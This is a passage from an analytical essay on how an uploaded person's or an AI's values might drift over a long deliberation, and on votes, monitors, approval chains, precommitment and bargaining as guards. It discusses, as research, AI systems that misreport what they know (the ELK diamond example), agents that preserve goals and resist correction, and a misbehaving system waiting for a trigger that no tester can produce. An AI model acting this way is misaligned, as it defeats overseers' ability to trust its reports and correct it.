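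Forethought wrote mainly about newly designed AI systems, but warns that frequent resets and some kinds of testing would raise severe ethical problems if used on human minds. Ruth might agree to the plan on her first day and still beg to keep running when her hour is up. Forethought also notes that copies of a human can conflict because each cares about her own happiness. So a panel of newly started Ruths would not be neutral on how long such copies should live.

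### Why more votes stop helping

If copies of Ruth give different answers, the engineers can take the majority's. Suppose that each copy has a 10% chance of giving an answer that her starting standards wouldn't support, and that these errors are independent. The chance that at least three of five copies are wrong is:

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.86%

If there is also a 5% chance that something misleads all the copies together, the majority is wrong in all of those cases and in 0.86% of the rest, or about 5.8% of the time overall (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086).

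| Copies voting | Majority wrong, independent errors only | Majority wrong, with a 5% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 7.7% |
| 5 | 0.86% | 5.8% |
| 11 | 0.03% | 5.03% |

If the copies' errors are independent, going from five copies to eleven makes a mistake almost thirty times less likely. With the shared cause, the extra copies hardly help, and no number of copies can bring the risk below 5%.

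Copies of one person share causes of error because they have the same brain, memories and habits. If the software contains no randomness and five copies have exactly the same experience, all five will give the same answer, and the engineers will learn no more from a vote than from asking one copy. The engineers have to vary the copies' circumstances to make their errors differ.

This can work well when the engineers know the shared cause. Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that the order of cases affects even professional philosophers' judgments. If every copy of Ruth reads the cases in the same order, the order misleads them all in the same way. Giving each copy a random order misleads them in different directions, so a majority vote can cancel much of the effect. But the engineers can't vary Ruth's career as a judge, which all the copies share, or a blind spot that nobody has noticed. Forethought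 therefore recommends majority votes for drift that is effectively random.

Majority voting makes a mistake more likely when each copy is already more likely than not to make it. If an argument fools each copy with a probability of 60%, then even if the copies err independently, a majority of five will accept it about 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time.

A critic of Forethought's paper gave an example in which every voter would be wrong. A civilization has permanently committed itself to producing as much pleasure as possible. One of its AI systems finds an argument that a new material would generate twice as much pleasure from the same resources. But the argument relies on a flaw in reasoning that is widespread in the civilization, and the material actually produces something else. Voters would approve the material, and an inspection of the civilization's stored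 goals would find nothing wrong.

Adding people other than Ruth would reduce the shared causes, since someone with a different upbringing probably has different blind spots. But these people also start with different values, so when they outvote Ruth, she may have made a mistake, or they may just want something else. Their votes on whether an argument is valid are easier to interpret than their votes on whether its conclusion describes a good future.

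### Sending copies to explore dangerous ideas

Some ideas might be valuable or corrupting, and Ruth can't tell which until she has thought about them. Carlsmith imagines his ghost creating copies of itself and building a civilization outside the ordinary world. When one ghost tries something that might corrupt it, many others support it and examine what happens.

A reader of his essay suggested a more specific procedure. A supervising copy asks many explorers to enter a secure room and then locks it. They pursue the risky line of thought and write down their conclusion. The supervisor may read it only if every explorer passes a lie-detector test while saying she did not come across a dangerous idea. The explorers could go on living comfortably in their simulation, even if they could never affect anything outside it.

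The lie detector would catch a Ruth who had come to want to deceive her supervisor, but not one whom the egoist novel had converted, because she would sincerely believe that she had learned something important. Requiring every explorer to pass helps if the idea sometimes fails to convert people. If each of ten explorers independently has a 90% chance of being converted, there is a 65% chance that at least one will not be and can report that her colleagues have turned selfish, but if the idea converts everybody, all ten will pass.

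The supervisor could do better by asking the explorers for facts instead of their opinion of the idea. Each explorer might say before going in how much she would give up to spare a stranger a year of pain, then answer again afterwards. The supervisor would see only the size of the change. In a related Forethought proposal for AI systems, a supervisor monitors selected parts of another system's thinking and can notice a large change in its goals without seeing what caused it. Many supervisors could each look at a small part, to reduce the risk to any one of them. Monitoring Ruth this way would require identifying which patterns in her brain correspond to her values, and nobody knows how to do that.

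Testers could also learn a lot from her behaviour. Forethought imagines holding thousands of conversations with copies of one person, some in relaxing situations and some in very stressful ones, and letting other copies live for years in different surroundings. It thinks these tests alone would give an excellent understanding of the person's goals.

Still, testers can't stage every situation. A system that intended to misbehave could wait for a signal that it could recognize but no tester could produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. Ruth may have no such plan, but she will meet some situations for the first time outside any test. One is knowing that her answer will really decide the future, which a rehearsal can't fully reproduce if she suspects it is a rehearsal.

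These methods can also detect that values have changed more easily than they can show whether the change is drift. If ten explorers come back willing to give up less for strangers, the idea may have corrupted them, or it may have given them a good reason to think they had been neglecting their families.

### What parallel runs can reveal

The engineers can also run the whole deliberation several times from the same snapshot, with different colleagues, reading orders and surroundings. If only one of ten copies of Ruth comes to think that promises bind nobody, the engineers have a reason to look at what that copy read.

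Suppose that a particular kind of drift affects each run with an independent probability q, and that all the unaffected runs agree. With k runs, the chance that the engineers see a disagreement is:

1 − qᵏ − (1 − q)ᵏ

| Chance of drift in each run | Chance that ten runs disagree | Chance that all ten have drifted |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 65% | almost 0 |
| 50% | 99.8% | 0.1% |
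| 90% | 65% | 35% |
| 99% | 9.6% | 90% |

Disagreement is equally likely at 1% and at 99%, but at 1% the runs usually agree because none of them has drifted, and at 99% because all of them have. If Ruth has a strong tendency to become callous after two centuries as an upload, the engineers will probably see ten calm Ruths who all agree with each other.

Disagreement doesn't identify the faulty run, either. If seven runs reject promises and three keep them, the three may be the ones that still meet Ruth's starting standards. Newly started Ruths could hear representatives of both sides, some hearing the majority's case first and others the minority's. The engineers would then learn which conclusion she finds more persuasive, but a majority that has spent centuries on its arguments may just be better at presenting them.

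In the discussion of Forethought's paper, one participant agreed that it is an open question whether a civilization's thinking would converge on the truth, but guessed that competent civilizations that aim for the correct answer would probably find it where one is well defined. Such civilizations could repeat their reasoning under many conditions and have many different people review it. It may also be hard for many open-minded people to stay wrong forever if they have unlimited time and want to get things right. The participant was more pessimistic about people strongly attached to their current views. The guess that competent civilizations would succeed is plausible for factual errors, but open-mindedness is one of the standards that could fade during a long deliberation, and it could fade each time the deliberation is repeated.

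### Letting each version choose the next

The engineers could let Ruth change in small steps and have each version approve the next in advance, instead of comparing a very late Ruth with the original. People already do this in a modest way. One reader of Carlsmith's essay observed that somebody trying to solve a philosophical problem while tired and cold will first get warm and rest. With more money, she might organize a conference. Each time, she passes the question to a version of herself with more time or better help.

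Christiano suggested extending this in a comment on the essay. We can often trust a slightly improved version of ourselves to choose the next improvement better than we could, so we might take "little baby steps", with each version approving the next. This avoids the main weakness of self-approval, because the person judging each change has not yet undergone it. For example, Ruth would not have chosen to be brainwashed, even though she would praise it afterward.

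Christiano didn't claim that this settles how to reflect. The first few steps remove obvious problems, such as the risk of disaster or the pressure of competing with other people. After that, somebody still has to decide which kinds of improvement are best. He thought that even the simple steps involve values, because a person has conflicting desires and an improvement may favour some of them over others. Ten years of quiet might make Ruth more patient, for example, but also less angry about injustice.

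Another reader would trust an improved self only within the range that human evolution had produced, and expected familiar instincts to start to fail beyond it. By this standard, Ruth could safely approve a good night's sleep or a course in statistics, but her confidence in a copy with twice her memory would be much less reliable.

### The 2021 version of indirect normativity

Christiano later built a similar chain into a revised form of indirect normativity. The revision appears in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 report by ARC, an alignment research group he founded. In his 2012 proposal, an AI's goal depended on what a person with an unlimited computer would eventually decide. In the 2021 version, it depends on a series of people who live in the real world while their AI protects them.

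Suppose the AI can bring about several versions of tomorrow. In one, Ruth sleeps well and talks to her sister, and in another a stranger shouts at her all day. Today's Ruth can choose which of these Ruths she would rather trust to decide what the universe should look like in a million years, even though she can't answer that question herself. The Ruth she picks then chooses among versions of the following day. After very many choices, the chain reaches people who understand the main considerations well enough to judge the long-term results of the AI's actions. The AI acts now on its predictions of what they would conclude.

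Christiano told a reader that he had changed the definition because an AI capable of gaining power might not be able to reason about the old one, an abstract computation. The new one relies on fairly easy predictions about people, and on predictions about the future that any AI would need to gain power. He also worried that the hypothetical people in the 2012 version were very different from real people and might reach bad conclusions. Ideally, the people in the new chain would be indistinguishable from those who will actually exist, so Ruth would never realize that she exists only in a definition.

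The definition depends on an AI that reports honestly on what is happening to these people. Most of the report is about how to get an AI to do this. In its running example, an AI guards a diamond. Someone may tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be in the room, and the AI may know that the diamond is gone. Training might teach the AI to say what a human watching the camera would believe, instead of what the AI knows. For Ruth, the equivalent would be an AI that reports that she is safe and thinking freely because she looks contented, although it knows that someone has been manipulating her. ARC regarded the problem as open and was pessimistic about solving it, without further research, for AI systems that have learned to search or plan.

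The AI also has to learn from later people when an earlier choice has gone wrong. The reader asked how a person far down the chain, thinking about her own life, could advise today's Ruth. Christiano answered that she would only have to say what she wanted for her own future. If the AI had failed to protect her or gather enough resources, it couldn't give her what she asked for, so it would look for a different path from the start.

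Christiano then described a weakness in this answer. A later Ruth may become wise enough to see that something in her past was bad. If she reports it, the AI will avoid the path that leads to her and she will never exist, so she has a motive to keep quiet. He said it wasn't really clear how to handle this. If what she regrets is a mistake in her early deliberation, he thought any approach would basically have the same problem. This also makes drift harder to detect, because the version of Ruth who best understands what went wrong may not report it.

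ARC did not intend the AI to do people's moral thinking for them. In *How is ARC planning to use ELK*, an online discussion of the report, an ARC researcher writes that people should decide when and how AI takes part in their reflection, rather than having competition force the decision on them. Every proposal the researcher had seen for replacing ordinary moral deliberation with AI seemed really bad to them.

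### Approved at every step and rejected at the end

A chain of approvals can still lead Ruth somewhere that she would have refused to go. On her first day, she thinks that people should run their own lives. Suppose that she and her successors approve these rules in turn, each of which seems to the previous version like a small improvement:

1. An AI warns people before they make a decision that is likely to hurt them.
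2. Because people ignore the warnings when they are upset, they must wait a day before acting.
3. Because some people still don't understand the risks after a day, they must pass a short test first.
4. Anyone who fails the test repeatedly gets a guardian, who makes their most important decisions.
5. Because people with guardians turn out to be healthier and happier, everyone gets one unless they opt out.
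6. Because the people who opt out are mostly those who need a guardian, nobody may opt out.

By rule 5, Ruth has lived for years among contented people with guardians, and she sees rule 6 as closing a loophole. The same rule would have horrified her on the first day. No version of her was careless or dishonest, but each compared the new rule with the one she was used to, and nobody compared it with the starting point.

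The same thing can happen with a strict numerical test. Suppose each version must agree with the one before her on 99% of a fixed list of moral questions. If each version changes her answers to a different 1% of the questions, the fiftieth successor will disagree with the first Ruth on half of them.

Carlsmith describes how this might feel to someone watching. At first he is strongly inclined to defer to his civilization of ghosts. He starts to lose confidence as the ghosts become more alien, and eventually he can't say whether they are still good by his standards. He doesn't identify a particular step at which they go wrong.

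Smaller steps are easier to judge, but the engineers then need more of them. Suppose that Ruth has a 20% chance of wrongly approving one large change, and that the engineers divide it into ten steps. If each step is a hundred times less risky than the whole change, the total risk falls to about 2%. If each is only ten times less risky, the total is still about 18%. Each step may also carry some minimum risk, however small the step is, perhaps because Ruth gets bored. If that minimum is 1%, a hundred tiny steps carry a total risk of about 63%, compared with 20% for the one large change.

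### Would the original Ruth understand the question?

One remedy is to ask the first Ruth as well as the latest one before every step. This works in the case of the guardians, because the first Ruth needs no special knowledge to understand a rule that nobody may opt out, and she would stop the sequence at that step if not earlier. But her refusal doesn't prove that a change is drift, and giving her a veto would also prevent her mistakes from being corrected.

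She is in a worse position when the question depends on ideas she lacks. Suppose that in year 700 her successors want to let uploads join their minds for part of each day. Their theory of what happens to each person during the joining takes thirty years to learn. The year-1 Ruth can't say whether joining would be more like a good conversation or like death. If she spends thirty years studying the theory, she will be exposed to much the same influences that may have corrupted her successors, and will no longer be the Ruth the engineers wanted to ask.

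If she hears a summary instead, much depends on who writes it. Forethought suggests having limited AI systems search for accurate summaries that would lead the less-informed original to reject a proposal, and letting her question parts of her successors' reasoning. The successors could then answer the objections. This is fairer than letting them write the only summary, but she still has to judge a dispute between experts in a subject she doesn't know.

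The engineers can treat her answer as evidence and set the bar for rejection high or low. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 proposals come from drift and the other 900 are sound:

| How she judges | Proposals from drift that she rejects | Sound proposals that she rejects | Share of her rejections that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects whatever sounds wrong | 90 of 100 | 270 of 900 | 25% |
| Rejects only what seems certainly wrong | 50 of 100 | 18 of 900 | 74% |

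These numbers are invented, but the trade-off is real. If Ruth objects whenever she is suspicious, she stops most of the drift but also many good ideas, whereas if she objects only when she is confident, she rarely blocks a good idea but lets half the drift through. A low bar for objecting makes more sense for decisions that nobody can reverse, because her successors can bring back a sound proposal later with a better explanation.

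The successors must also be limited in how often they can consult her, because each newly started Ruth has no memory of the previous consultations. If she has a 2% chance of approving a bad proposal with any one wording, successors who try a hundred wordings have an 87% chance of getting approval at least once. They may do this honestly, thinking they are just looking for a clear explanation. The engineers should fix the number of consultations in advance and keep every refusal on record.

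A partial solution is to keep snapshots from many different years and put each question to the earliest Ruth who can understand it. The Ruth of year 1 can judge whether people may refuse a guardian. A question about insects might go to the Ruth of year 40, who has studied animal minds but knows nothing of the later disputes. A question about the joined minds might have to wait for the Ruth of year 690, and if she had already drifted, no earlier version could tell the engineers.

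## Can binding rules prevent drift without making mistakes permanent?

Binding rules can prevent some kinds of drift, but a rule that stops Ruth's successors from abandoning a good value usually makes it harder for them to correct a bad one. Rules work best against short-lived influences that she can foresee. She can write these rules on her first day, before disputes arise that she wouldn't understand.

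### Ulysses at the mast

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song draws sailors to their deaths. He tells his crew to block their ears with wax, tie him to the mast, and tie him tighter if he begs to go free. The political theorist Jon Elster made this the standard example of self-binding, or precommitment. In the preface to a later book, Elster writes that the title essay of *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979) tried to characterize self-binding and illustrate it with examples from human and animal behaviour.

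Elster's definition, as Verbeek (2007) reports it, compares the options a person has at time 2 if she binds herself at time 1 with those she has if she doesn't:

options if bound ⊂ options if not bound

The symbol means that she keeps some of the options she would have had, loses at least one, and gains none. On Elster's account, a person prefers one thing to another exactly when she would choose it over the other. Nobody can then choose against her preference of the moment, so Ulysses needs ropes because he can't just resolve to stay on the ship. If he is right, Ruth can't protect her concern for animals by promising herself to keep it. She has to take some options away from her future self, who may lose that concern.

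In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In the story this is fairly easy, because Circe has warned Ulysses about the song, it affects him only near the Sirens, and afterwards he is glad of the ropes. In *Ethics, Law, and Self-Command*, the economist Thomas Schelling defines the general case as a person acting decisively at a particular moment when her preferences differ from those she had in advance. His examples include panicking and spending on binges.

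If Ruth's interest in other people fades over three hundred years, there is no such moment for the ropes to cover, and there may be no later Ruth who is glad she was tied.

### The young Russian's land

In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) describes a case closer to hers. A young nineteenth-century Russian expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and asks her to promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them she should think he has ceased to exist. Years later, middle-aged and cynical, he asks her to revoke the document.

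Parfit contrasts the husband with someone who asks a friend never to give him cigarettes. Addiction clouds judgment, as the Sirens' song does, so the friend can ignore the begging. But the husband is calm and understands the document, and most people believe that a person of sound mind can always release others from their promises to him. To refuse him, his wife could treat his change of mind as proof that he can no longer judge properly, but the same reasoning would apply to anyone who disagrees with his younger self. Otherwise, she has to think that she made her promise to an earlier self who no longer exists to release her.

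Parfit supports this with the view that a person survives in much the same way as a nation does. On this view, survival consists of connections of memory, character and intention, which can be strong or weak. When they are weak enough, it makes sense to speak of an earlier and a later self. He claims that this view makes the wife's attitude more plausible, not that it proves her right.

The connections between the Ruths of year 1 and year 900 could be weaker than any within a human life. That gives the engineers a reason to keep their promises to the first Ruth even if a later one tries to cancel them. Parfit compares such promises to a commitment, made to someone now dead, to help his children. But weak connections also undermine Ruth's own promises. If someone says "I, and all my later selves, shall help you", Parfit finds it plausible to reply that she can bind only her present self. The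 engineers would therefore do better to promise Ruth that they won't run certain software than to rely on her promise never to ask for it.

The Russian's case is persuasive partly because readers sympathize with the peasants. A young landowner who thought peasants fit only to serve could sign a similar document to stop himself from giving them anything if he grew kinder with age. His wife could keep her promise for the same reasons as the Russian's wife.

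Sebo (2014) argues in *The Just Soul* that one person's selves at different times can owe each other justice much as different people do. They should jointly commit to fair laws and bind each other only as far as enforcing those laws requires. By this standard, the Ruth of year 1 may stop a later Ruth from ending copies who want to live, but may not choose the later Ruth's music.

Ruth has another reason to bind her successors, because she is deciding for everyone. People who accepted the plan because of the values she had on the first day can reasonably object if someone with different values takes over. A later Ruth may live as she likes, but that doesn't entitle her to give the final answer. This argument supports rules about who keeps the power to decide much more strongly than it supports rules about how Ruth must live.

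### Would a rational agent protect its goals anyway?

Some AI researchers expect a capable agent to protect its goals even if nobody gives it rules. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have a drive to preserve their goals unless their designers counteract it, because an agent is more likely to reach its present goal if its future versions still pursue it. Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) includes a proof that an agent that modifies itself only when it expects a strict gain will not change its utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes.

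Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out when the argument holds. In their model, an agent does two things at each step. It acts on the world, and it chooses the utility function or the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that it will use at the next step. They compare three agents:

- A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have by then. Its best plan is to adopt one that gives every outcome the top score.
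- An ignorant agent uses its present function but doesn't foresee that changing itself will change its later actions. It is indifferent to such changes and may ruin itself by accident.
- A realistic agent uses its present function and foresees how its changed self would act. If it starts by choosing optimally, every later version it creates also acts optimally by the original function.

In one example, a chess program finds a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 for every outcome. A hedonistic program uses the bug and becomes indifferent to chess. A realistic one predicts that its future self would play badly after the change, so it leaves the function alone.

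Ruth would be acting like the hedonistic agent if she entered a bliss machine because she would love it once inside, and like the ignorant agent if she made herself less prone to boredom without asking what boredom does for her. She would be acting like the realistic agent if she asked what the edited Ruth would do and judged that by her current values.

But perfect goal preservation is a kind of lock-in, because a realistic agent also preserves mistakes in its goal. Everitt and colleagues warn that if the designers specified the goal wrongly, the agent will resist correction. If the designers meant it to learn its goal from experience, it will want to modify itself to stop learning.

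### What happens when the agent makes small errors

The theorem about realistic agents also assumes that they never choose badly. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) studied agents whose choices can fall short of the best available by a small amount, ε. The agents discount the future, so a unit of utility one step later counts for γ units now, where γ is less than 1.

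Discounting allows a small error to grow. A loss of δ at step t looks like a loss of only γᵗ⁻¹δ from step 1. The agent may therefore accept a change to itself as long as γᵗ⁻¹δ is no more than ε, which makes the largest possible loss at step t:

min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The second term is the most utility that the agent could ever get from that point on. If γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.01, that maximum is 100, and the worst case develops as follows:

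| Step | Largest expected loss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 101 | 0.03 |
| 501 | 1.5 |
| 701 | 11 |
| 918 | 100 |

With one step a year, an almost perfect agent could become worthless before Ruth's thousand years are over. An agent that discounts more heavily could lose everything much sooner, by step 67 if γ is 0.9 and ε is the same.

Errors of knowledge don't grow in this way. If an agent always chooses optimally but its utility function is wrong by up to ε at each step, its loss is at most 2ε/(1 − γ) at any time. With a discount factor γ of 0.99 and an error of 0.01 per step, the bound is 2 out of 100 in both year 1 and year 1,000.

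These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent will deteriorate so badly. In their model, the agent can modify itself without limit, and no humans can correct it. The growth also depends on discounting, so an agent that cared about year 900 as much as today would avoid it. Ruth probably wouldn't, because turning down her boredom helps with this week's proof, and the harm may take centuries to appear.

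### Why the theorems don't cover a person

Ruth has no fixed utility function to consult before each change. When she gives up a hatred she is ashamed of, she improves by her own standards. The realistic agent cannot improve its values in this way, because its utility function is its only standard of value.

The theorems also cover only changes that an agent chooses. Everitt and colleagues point out that ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification in their model, because a policy already specifies the agent's response to every possible experience. Suppose Ruth reads the novel that turns altruists into egoists. Her first-day policy, then, already included becoming an egoist after reading it, so a theorem that guarantees she will never replace that policy with a worse one doesn't prevent the change.

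Both papers also assume that the agent cares only about what happens in the world, and not about changes in itself for their own sake. Ruth cares what sort of person she becomes. This could protect her better than the model suggests, since she might refuse an edit that would serve her other goals if it would also make her callous. But it could also lead her to admire a new kind of character and change herself to match it.

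The general argument for protecting one's goals still gives her a reason to adopt rules. But it applies equally to a zealot, so she can't use it to work out which rules would be good.

### When a rule is worth its cost

In a simple model, 30% of the principles Ruth starts with are mistaken. In each century, her society corrects each mistaken principle with probability c and corrupts each sound one with probability d. In the long run, the mistaken share approaches d/(c + d), whatever it was at the start. If she adopts a binding rule that locks in all her principles, the share stays at 30%.

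| Situation | c | d | Mistaken after 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything locked in | 0 | 0 | 30% |
| Society learns much faster than it drifts | 20% | 2% | 11% |
| The same society with a rule that halves both | 10% | 1% | 16% |
| The same society with a rule aimed mainly at drift | 15% | 0.5% | 8% |
| Society drifts as fast as it learns | 5% | 5% | 43% |

The numbers are invented, and nobody knows which row would describe a society of uploads. Locking everything in is better than leaving everything open only if the starting share of mistakes is below d/(c + d). If a rule slows learning and drift by the same proportion, the society reaches the same end state more slowly. Ruth should therefore look for rules that block drift but allow most learning.

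### Rules that Ruth could adopt

Limits on self-editing protect Ruth from a series of edits in which each one changes the person who judges the next. The worst edits are those that prevent their own reversal. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill imagines a zealot who makes himself permanently certain of his religion, and someone who chooses to want to obey a teacher and to want to keep that wish. MacAskill thinks ordinary people might make such edits too, under social pressure to make certain views unthinkable for themselves. If Ruth banned only edits of this kind, she would give up very little learning. If she banned all edits, she would give up more, because she couldn't use one to get rid of the shameful hatred. She could also allow edits that expire after a month. If she edited out her boredom, for example, it would return before she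 decided whether to renew the edit.

Quarantining dangerous ideas is a way to guard against corruption by arguments. Seneca tells how Julius Caesar, after winning a civil war, found letters that other men had written to his rival Pompey, and burned them so that they couldn't make him angry. In doing so, he gave up the chance to learn who had opposed him. Ruth could similarly refuse to hear any argument that had corrupted one of her copies, but she would lose whatever truth it contained. Forethought's earlier work on lock-in notes that an institution could ban all reasoning that might plausibly cause drift, but that this would halt progress in philosophy. Ruth's project depends on that progress, so such a ban would end it.

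A narrower ban needs a censor, who will apply the values of the time. Pope Innocent III presumably thought he was containing a dangerous idea when he launched a crusade in 1209 against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. MacAskill estimates that about 200,000 Cathars were killed, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared from Europe.

Waiting periods protect against moods, panics and charming speakers. If a passing enthusiasm has an even chance of fading each month, only one in 4,096 will outlast a one-year wait. The wait does almost nothing against slow drift, because if Ruth has gradually stopped caring about strangers, she will feel the same next year. It also delays every discovery, though it blocks none permanently. If Ruth has to make 100 major decisions in sequence and wait a year before each, she will be waiting for a tenth of her thousand years. The engineers also have to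 specify whether they mean a subjective year or a calendar year, since an upload running a thousand times faster than a brain experiences almost three years in one calendar day. A wait of one subjective year would give people outside less than nine hours to object.

A ban on irreversible acts doesn't stop Ruth's values from drifting, but it limits the harm she can do before she recovers. It also prevents her from learning things that people can learn only by making a commitment, such as what it is like to raise a child. The ban can be hard to apply because refusing to act may be irreversible too. If rivals claim distant stars while Ruth is still thinking, and each star is easy to defend, she may never get another chance to claim them.

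A series of reversible acts can also have a permanent result. MacAskill describes leaders who can keep power for ten years, use that time to secure the next twenty, and use the twenty to secure forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity". Seven such terms, each twice as long as the last, total 1,270 years. Each term would look temporary if checked separately, so the ban has to cover acts that make later acts harder to reverse.

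### A constitution that is hard to amend

A constitution can protect a whole society from a sudden shift in opinion, and from lineages that gain votes by copying themselves. It resembles Ulysses's ropes less than it seems to, because its founders mostly bind newcomers who never agreed to it. Suppose that Ruth's and Victor's lineages start with equal numbers, and that Victor's again grows 1% faster in each period. The share of votes needed for an amendment determines how long it takes before his copies can rewrite the constitution alone:

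| Votes needed to amend | Periods until Victor's copies can do it alone | Minority that can block a correction |
|---|---|---|
| More than half | 1 | half |
| Two-thirds | 70 | just over a third |
| 90% | 221 | just over 10% |
| 99% | 462 | just over 1% |

A high threshold delays the takeover but doesn't stop it. It also means that if 85% of the society discovers that octopuses feel pain, the other 15% can keep a rule that ignores that pain.

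Advanced AI could make a constitution far more durable than this. MacAskill describes an AI whose goal is to enforce a constitution. Copies of the original AI would be stored, and people could restart them to check on its successors. An amendment threshold would then matter only if the constitution included a way to amend it. Two countries could similarly make a permanent treaty if each could verify that the other's military and police AI systems would obey it.

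Ruth could limit the harm from mistakes by entrenching conditions for thinking well instead of conclusions. Her constitution might guarantee free speech and the right to leave, and ban irreversible edits, but leave the moral status of octopuses to ordinary votes. These rules can still be wrong, but a society that keeps them has a better chance of finding out that they are.

Forethought's *Better Futures* lists explicitly temporary commitments as one way to keep options open. If every rule lapses after fifty years, for example, no mistake survives just because nobody has the votes to repeal it. But the people who decide whether to renew a rule may have drifted, and they may let it lapse when they need it most. Temporary rules therefore protect much better against passing dangers, such as those of the first decades after people learn to edit their minds, than against changes that take centuries.

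### The long reflection

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a long reflection, in which humanity would make itself safe and settle what it values before doing anything irreversible. This would apply several of these rules to everyone. Ord doesn't expect everyone to take up philosophy, and other projects would continue meanwhile.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill thinks the full proposal is unlikely to happen and suggests a weaker goal, a world that keeps its options open and lets different societies try different ways of living. He recognizes the paradox that people would have to lock in some institutions, such as free speech, to stop anyone from locking in their values.

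Robin Hanson argued in 2021 that the long reflection was a very bad idea. To prevent irreversible changes everywhere, some authority would need great power over how people used new technology and where they settled, and it might never let the reflection end. The people doing the reflecting would also lose a major source of evidence, because much of what we know about good ways to live comes from people who tried something new without asking the rest of the world. MacAskill's weaker version keeps more of that evidence but protects Ruth's society less, since one of the experiments might be a lineage like Victor's.

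Hanson's objection is strong against a single world authority, but removing all the rules wouldn't keep the future open either. MacAskill thinks advanced AI could soon end much of the upheaval that has prevented anyone from controlling the long-term future. For instance, rulers have always died, and no one could precisely choose the next generation's values. He cites Max Planck's suggestion that science advances as older generations die and newer ones replace them, and thinks moral progress may work the same way. Uploads don't age, and a society that designs its new members can make sure they agree with the old ones. Its members might then sincerely support the prevailing values forever, even if no law stopped them from changing their minds.

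He also explains why people would want this. Someone who values democracy doesn't want to risk a fascist takeover in three hundred years, so leaving the question open can seem reckless. A fascist would reason the same way about democracy. MacAskill expects about a third of the variance in how good the future could be to disappear this century, mostly through events other than human extinction or an AI takeover. This is a personal estimate not based on data, but if it is roughly right, a long reflection would have to start before many of the options are gone.

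### Bargaining after values have diverged

A society can also let its members' values diverge and have them bargain over the results. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes two ways a future society might deliberately reach a nearly ideal outcome. In one, most people come to hold the right moral view and want to act on it. In the other, only some people do, and they get much of what they want by trading with everyone else. The essay considers the second more likely. Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, a summary of the essay, adds that such a future is very unlikely by default.

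Trade helps most when groups want different things. Suppose that after five hundred years Ruth's lineage mainly wants to protect wild animals, while Victor's wants computing power. They have to divide an island full of animals and a desert that suits solar panels. On a scale where owning both is worth 100, Ruth's lineage values the island at 80 and the desert at 20, and Victor's values them the other way round.

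| Arrangement | Value to Ruth's lineage | Value to Victor's lineage |
|---|---|---|
| Fight for everything, with even odds and a fifth of the value destroyed | 40 | 40 |
| Split each place in half | 50 | 50 |
| Ruth's lineage takes the island, Victor's takes the desert | 80 | 80 |

In a bargain, neither lineage has to persuade the other or work out which of them has drifted. The engineers could also use bargaining if ten separate runs of Ruth's deliberation ended in disagreement. If they instead adopted one run's answer at random, and only one run had kept her original values, there would be a 90% chance that those values had no influence. A bargain would guarantee those values some influence.

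The method works badly when one group cares about what happens on the other's land. If Victor's lineage ends thousands of unwilling copies in the desert every day, Ruth's lineage can't be content with its island. It could offer some of the island in return for a ban, but then Victor's lineage would have a motive to start cruel projects just to win concessions for stopping them. *Better Futures* treats such threats as a separate problem for compromise. A treaty could forbid concessions to anyone who makes threats, though the parties would have to distinguish a threat from something the other side really wants to do.

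Bargains also favour those who already have power. The animals on the island are protected only because Ruth's lineage wants them to be, and if that lineage stops caring, it can trade the protection away. The two lineages could prevent this by making the protection permanent while Ruth's lineage still cares. They would then be in the position of the young Russian, and their descendants might learn that a different rule would have been better for the animals.

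## Do AI systems that stand in for human deliberators drift?

AI systems that might stand in for Ruth drift in some conditions. The better models tested so far keep to a simple assigned goal under pressure, but many stop pursuing it when they take over from an agent that has already drifted. These experiments are extremely short compared with a thousand years. Most of them also measure whether a model follows its instructions, and that can change while its values stay the same.

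Nobody can upload Ruth, but language models already do research, so the engineers might turn to an AI instead. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) noted in *Technical Report* that AI agents could by then solve engineering and research problems that take a human expert an hour, and agents now handle much longer tasks. The engineers could ask an AI for its own answer to the question or ask it to imitate Ruth answering. An imitation trained on her letters and judgments would be a simulation of her, not an emulation.

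### Proposals to let an AI deliberate

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), by a visiting scholar at Forethought who writes as Bentham's Bulldog, argues that people should eventually give most high-stakes decisions to AIs whose values change through reflection. Bentham's Bulldog thinks that such AIs could be wiser and quicker than people, and that AIs fixed to today's values would make today's moral mistakes permanent.

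The essay sets conditions for the handover. There should be strong evidence that the AIs are not scheming. They should be good at philosophy and have a record of sound decisions in lower-stakes work, such as running a company. They should be willing to change their values, but their preferences should be stable enough to change only for good reasons. Bentham's Bulldog accepts that current AIs fail this last condition. It is also the hardest to check, because doing so requires a way to tell learning from drift.

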